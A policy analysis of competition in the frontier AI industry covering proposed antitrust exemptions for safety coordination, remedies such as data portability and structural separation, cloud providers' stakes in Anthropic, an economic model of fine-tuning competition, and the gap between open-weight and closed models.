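On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a limited exemption from competition law that would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate defences in good faith (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The bill covers model theft, distillation by foreign adversaries, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. Price-fixing, market division and boycotts would remain illegal. Supporters, including Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argue that attackers target more than one company and that existing law protects the exchange of information about cyber threats but not about other AI risks.

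A House proposal from June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), went further by also letting companies agree to delay training or release if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for safety. One weakness is that the government would have to keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn of an agreement. Another is that the draft expressly excludes price-fixing and market division only for information sharing, not for agreed delays, although the safety-only requirement should exclude most such abuses.

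Latta's draft also affects customer data, because it would let companies exchange data about a threat. To investigate an attack, one provider might send another its customers' prompts. The recipient could use the prompts only for security and would need internal controls to enforce that limit. The exemption covers only antitrust law, so the first provider would still have to keep its confidentiality promises.

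In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had enacted no such exemption by the time of the *Buist* suit, and none appears to have become law since.

AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broader antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep challengers out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How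 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose a structure for safety talks.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would save the leaders money on computing while their existing products kept earning. But an agreement among the leaders alone would give them little protection, because companies outside it could use the time to catch up. It would protect the leaders much better if the government then imposed the same limits on everyone else. Under the racing model, an agreement may also be dangerous because companies must learn how far along their rivals are to agree on a pace, and if the agreement collapsed they would resume the race with that knowledge.

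Most of the unnamed antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A letter issued quickly could reassure companies that want to exchange details of attacks or test each other's models, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

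One of the Chamber's experts would rather regulate frontier AI in advance. Congress could, for example, require every provider of the most capable models to monitor for misuse across requests, and let each provider decide whether it or the customer stores the text. Providers would not need to reach an agreement with each other, and none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the monitoring. President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September, so such a law seems unlikely while he is in office.

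## Would these remedies reduce the power of the leading labs?

The leading labs have several kinds of power, and most competition remedies affect only one or two of them. A provider has pricing power if it can charge well above its costs without losing many customers. It may also be able to enter its customers' markets, learn from their requests how whole industries work, and influence the politicians and officials who write the rules. Pricing power can hurt people other than the provider's direct customers. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa quotes, argue that market power in AI causes a "double harm", because displaced workers earn less and pay more for AI.

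| Remedy | Pricing power | Entry into customers' markets | Knowledge of industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for training | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect | Limits learning from text, but not from usage signals |
| Data silo | No effect | Removes a head start | Keeps it from the teams that build products |
| Data sharing | Lowers it if newcomers can use the data | Lets more companies enter | Spreads it to more companies |
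| Portability | Lowers it by reducing switching costs | Little effect | No effect on what the provider has learned |
| Equal access to models | Limits price discrimination | Allows entry on equal terms | No effect |
| Separating models from applications | Uncertain | Ends it | Removes much of the reason to use it |

None of these remedies would do much to reduce the labs' political influence. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign organisation with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Anthropic could match that fund with about 0.6% of that revenue, so even a remedy that cost it a tenth of its sales would hardly limit its political spending.

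A provider can also gain influence over a government that depends on its models, but that influence is weaker if the government can switch providers. According to Brookings, in March 2026 the US Department of Defense was considering leaving Anthropic, its preferred AI supplier. Remedies that make switching easier would therefore help governments as well as companies.

### Computing power, capital and people

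Customer data is one of the cheaper things a frontier lab needs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It will spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). It also pays SpaceX, a competitor in AI, $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029 (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor).

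If Anthropic had to replace a million customer corrections by paying experts $500 for each example, it would spend $500 million, less than a tenth of one percent of its computing commitments. It could easily afford that, since it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before its shares began trading in November. A newcomer with $1 billion would spend half its money on the examples before it had trained anything. This fits the earlier finding that customer data protects the leaders from newcomers more than from each other.

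Experienced staff are scarce too. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology but did not acquire its customers, so it evidently valued the people and the technology more than the customers.

AI-assisted research may matter more than any of these advantages. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as describing a plan to have its models help build their successors, and as warning investors that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The plan depends on computing power and the work of Anthropic's own researchers, and no rule about customer data would affect either.

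Distribution is also valuable, but Anthropic depends on others for it. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after deducting fees.

Owning chips, a cloud business and user data does not guarantee customers. Google makes its own chips, runs a large cloud business and has far more user data than Anthropic, yet its share of enterprise API spending more than halved in a year. Its models were behind the frontier for much of that time. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's newest model was closer to the frontier than any of its models had been since February. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures told the Chinese newspaper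 *National Business Daily* that the most capable models win most of the spending but no company's lead is permanent (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

### If the data advantage disappeared

If every provider lost all its business customers' records and could collect no more, the general models would change little, because providers do not train on most of this material. Their coding and legal tools would improve more slowly, since developers would no longer see which suggestions users kept. Providers would also have to find promising markets through interviews and the business press, as other companies do.

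Removing the data advantage would help newcomers compete more in specialist applications than in the models underneath them. Harvey could compete with Claude for Legal on more equal terms, because its supplier would no longer know where legal tools fail. A company training a frontier model would still need tens of billions of dollars for computing.

### Who would gain?

Some of the companies that benefit most might already be bigger than the labs. A law firm using a right to portability could send its Claude history to Harvey, or to Microsoft, which sells its own contract-review tool and may already store the firm's documents and email. A data-sharing order would also favour large recipients, because they have the engineers and auditors to start using the data at once.

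Amazon and Google, two of the likely winners, partly own Anthropic. After the share sale, Amazon was due to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7%. At the offer price, the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into shares, raising its stake to 23.8% (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It is also one of several chip and cloud suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares.

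These shares give Amazon and Google little formal control. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The cloud companies' leverage comes from chips and sales channels. The filing, as EconoTimes quotes it, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

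Owning part of a lab only slightly reduces a cloud company's incentive to compete with it. If Amazon wins a customer from Anthropic and Anthropic loses $100 of profit, Amazon's share of that loss is $14.70. Amazon still gains if it earns more than that from the customer, which it can do by selling its own model or by renting out machines to run an open-weight one. A remedy that weakened the labs could therefore strengthen the cloud companies. Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud provider might favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or better access to computing power (Bologa).

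Lawmakers could exclude the largest companies from receiving the data. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule for connected products such as cars and tractors. Users have a right to share their data from these products with other companies, but they cannot use that right to send it to a DMA gatekeeper. The same rule for AI would direct more of the benefit to companies like Harvey. It would also stop a law firm from choosing Microsoft even if Microsoft had the best product, which is hard to reconcile with a right meant to give customers more choice.

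### Separating models from applications

Stucke and Ezrachi write that in a competitive AI industry, each layer of the supply chain would have several rivals and no company would operate on more than one layer. Structural separation would enforce the second requirement. Anthropic would have to sell Claude Code and Claude for Legal to a new owner, which would buy access to Claude as Cursor and Legora do. Anthropic would no longer have a legal product to favour, or much reason to study its customers' failure rates to build one.

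The best-known American precedent is the break-up of AT&T. Under a settlement that took effect in January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone networks and kept its long-distance, equipment and research businesses. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks and had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that patenting in telecommunications by American inventors rose by nearly a fifth after the break-up, mainly at companies with no ties to AT&T. But competition did not reach local calls for many years, and the regional companies gradually merged, with one of them buying AT&T in 2005 and taking its name.

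The break-up worked in long distance partly because nobody could cheaply build a second local network and the boundary between local and long-distance calls was fairly clear. Neither condition holds for AI. Several companies sell comparable models, and the boundary between a model and an application keeps changing. A model that can search a firm's files, edit a contract and email the result does work that needed a separate application two years earlier. A court would have to decide whether ChatGPT is an application or a model with a simple interface.

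The main objection is that integrated companies build better products. Brookings rejects a ban on providers' applications because, it argues, model developers bring special skills to fields such as coding. Sales support the objection. By Menlo Ventures' figures, the providers' own coding agents account for about a fifth of what businesses spend with the three leading labs, and most of those customers could have chosen an independent tool.

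Separation can also raise prices, because two companies each add a margin. Suppose 100,000 lawyers would use a contract tool if it were free, and each dollar added to the monthly price deters 1,000 of them. If running the tool costs nothing, a monopolist that owns both the model and the tool charges $50 and sells to 50,000 lawyers. After separation, the model company charges the application company $50 per lawyer, and the application company adds $25, so the price rises to $75 and only 25,000 lawyers buy. If competition between model providers lowers the model company's charge to $10, the final price is $55. Separation therefore costs customers most where one provider dominates, which is also where the case for it is strongest. Competition between several independent applications would reduce the second margin.

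A line-of-business limit is narrower. It might let a provider keep its coding tools but bar it from the legal market, or from any market where it supplied most of the models that other sellers used. Such limits barred AT&T's former local networks from long-distance calls, equipment manufacturing and, until 1991, information services. A federal judge spent more than a decade ruling on requests for exceptions before Congress replaced the system in 1996. AI products change faster than telephone services did, so exceptions would probably take up even more of a court's time. The limit would also deprive law firms of the half-price contract tool in the earlier example.

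Limits on acquisitions are easier to apply but would have applied to little of what the labs have done. Anthropic built Claude Code itself. A merger rule could have stopped OpenAI from buying Windsurf, but an effective rule would also have to cover hiring and licensing deals like Google's.

Merger control may matter more for the companies around the labs. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, through which many developers obtain open-weight models. Bologa points out that Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, and the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Nvidia has challenged an earlier EU review of its purchase of Run:ai, another company below that threshold, and the EU Court of Justice was due to rule in December 2026. Germany avoids this problem by also reviewing certain deals worth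 more than €400 million, whatever the target's revenue.

### Would more competition between applications help customers?

If the labs had to sell their applications, independent companies would compete with products built on the same models. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled a market like this, with one provider and two companies that fine-tune its model on their own data. Harvey and Thomson Reuters are their example. Each company chooses how much data V to use, and the quality of its product is

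q = α + V,

where α is the quality of the original model. Preparing the data costs the company c_V·V², and training on it costs the provider c_F·V². The provider sets a price for fine-tuning and another for running the model. The two companies choose their data, see each other's quality and then set their prices. Demand for the first company's product is

d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ_p(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂).

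θ_p and θ_q measure how readily customers switch to the other company for a lower price and for better quality, respectively. A policy that makes prices easier to compare raises θ_p, and one against exaggerated claims about AI products raises θ_q.

Stronger quality competition always increases consumer surplus, which is what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Stronger price competition increases it only if c_F + 2c_V is above a certain level. Lower prices reduce what companies gain from a better product, so they fine-tune less. When fine-tuning is cheap, and they would otherwise do a lot of it, the loss of quality can outweigh the lower price.

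Solving the equations for invented values shows how the result can change. In both rows, θ_p rises from 0.5 to 1 while θ_q stays at 1 and α stays at 0.

| c_F + 2c_V | Product price | Quality gained from fine-tuning | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Falls 5% | Falls 16% | Falls 4% |
| 6 | Falls 5% | Falls 7% | Rises 17% |

At one point in its policy discussion, the paper warns against price competition in fields such as healthcare, where data is expensive to prepare, but its propositions support the opposite advice. They also imply that policies promoting price competition will become less useful as computing gets cheaper. Subsidies for computing, which cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen already offer, are worth their cost only when computing and data preparation are cheap.

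Stronger quality competition raises the provider's profit and lowers the two companies' profits, because they buy more fine-tuning at a higher price. Published test scores for legal tools might therefore greatly benefit law firms but also enrich the model provider, which is a problem for anyone who wants to weaken the labs. Qian and colleagues assume a single provider that sells no applications, so their model cannot show whether separation is better than integration. Competition from other providers would probably limit some of the provider's profits.

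### Open-weight models and several suppliers

Even without these remedies, customers may be able to limit the labs' power by using open-weight models or several providers. The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
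|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall scores, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The last two figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All three figures compare released models, so they leave out the stronger models that the labs keep for themselves. The gap may not matter for much ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in August 2026 that two Chinese models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

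Open-weight models' share of usage depends on which customers are measured. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of labs, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). OpenRouter attracts people who shop around. Among the American enterprises in Menlo Ventures' survey, the open-weight share of usage was only 19%, and the open-weight share of spending fell from 6% to 4% in a year, even as usage grew. The leading labs evidently still charge far more for work that customers consider important.

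Open-weight models put the most pressure on prices where customers use a lot of text. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives the average prices in Menlo's survey as about $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. The legal-software company from the earlier examples makes two million requests a month, each using 25,000 tokens. Switching to an open-weight model would save it $28,500 a month, too little to recover its $1.2 million switching cost in two years. If it used agents that read ten times as much text, it would recover the cost in just over four months.

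Many companies already keep a second supplier. Of the 45 enterprises in Marshall's survey that had Anthropic's agent platform, 28 did not use it as their main platform. A second supplier helps a company that loses access to a model or faces a price rise, but both suppliers learn something about its business.

A company that runs a model on its own machines gives the labs no customer data, but few companies have the skills to do this well. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that such companies are "trading control for responsibility". Only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey had trained a model further for their own purposes, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Many customers who leave the labs therefore have to trust a hosting company or a cloud provider instead.

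The alternative also depends on decisions customers do not control. Chinese models received 89% of American enterprises' spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If Washington later banned Chinese models, or Moonshot stopped publishing its best ones, the copies companies had already downloaded would still work. But they would fall further behind with each new closed release, and the labs could then raise their prices.
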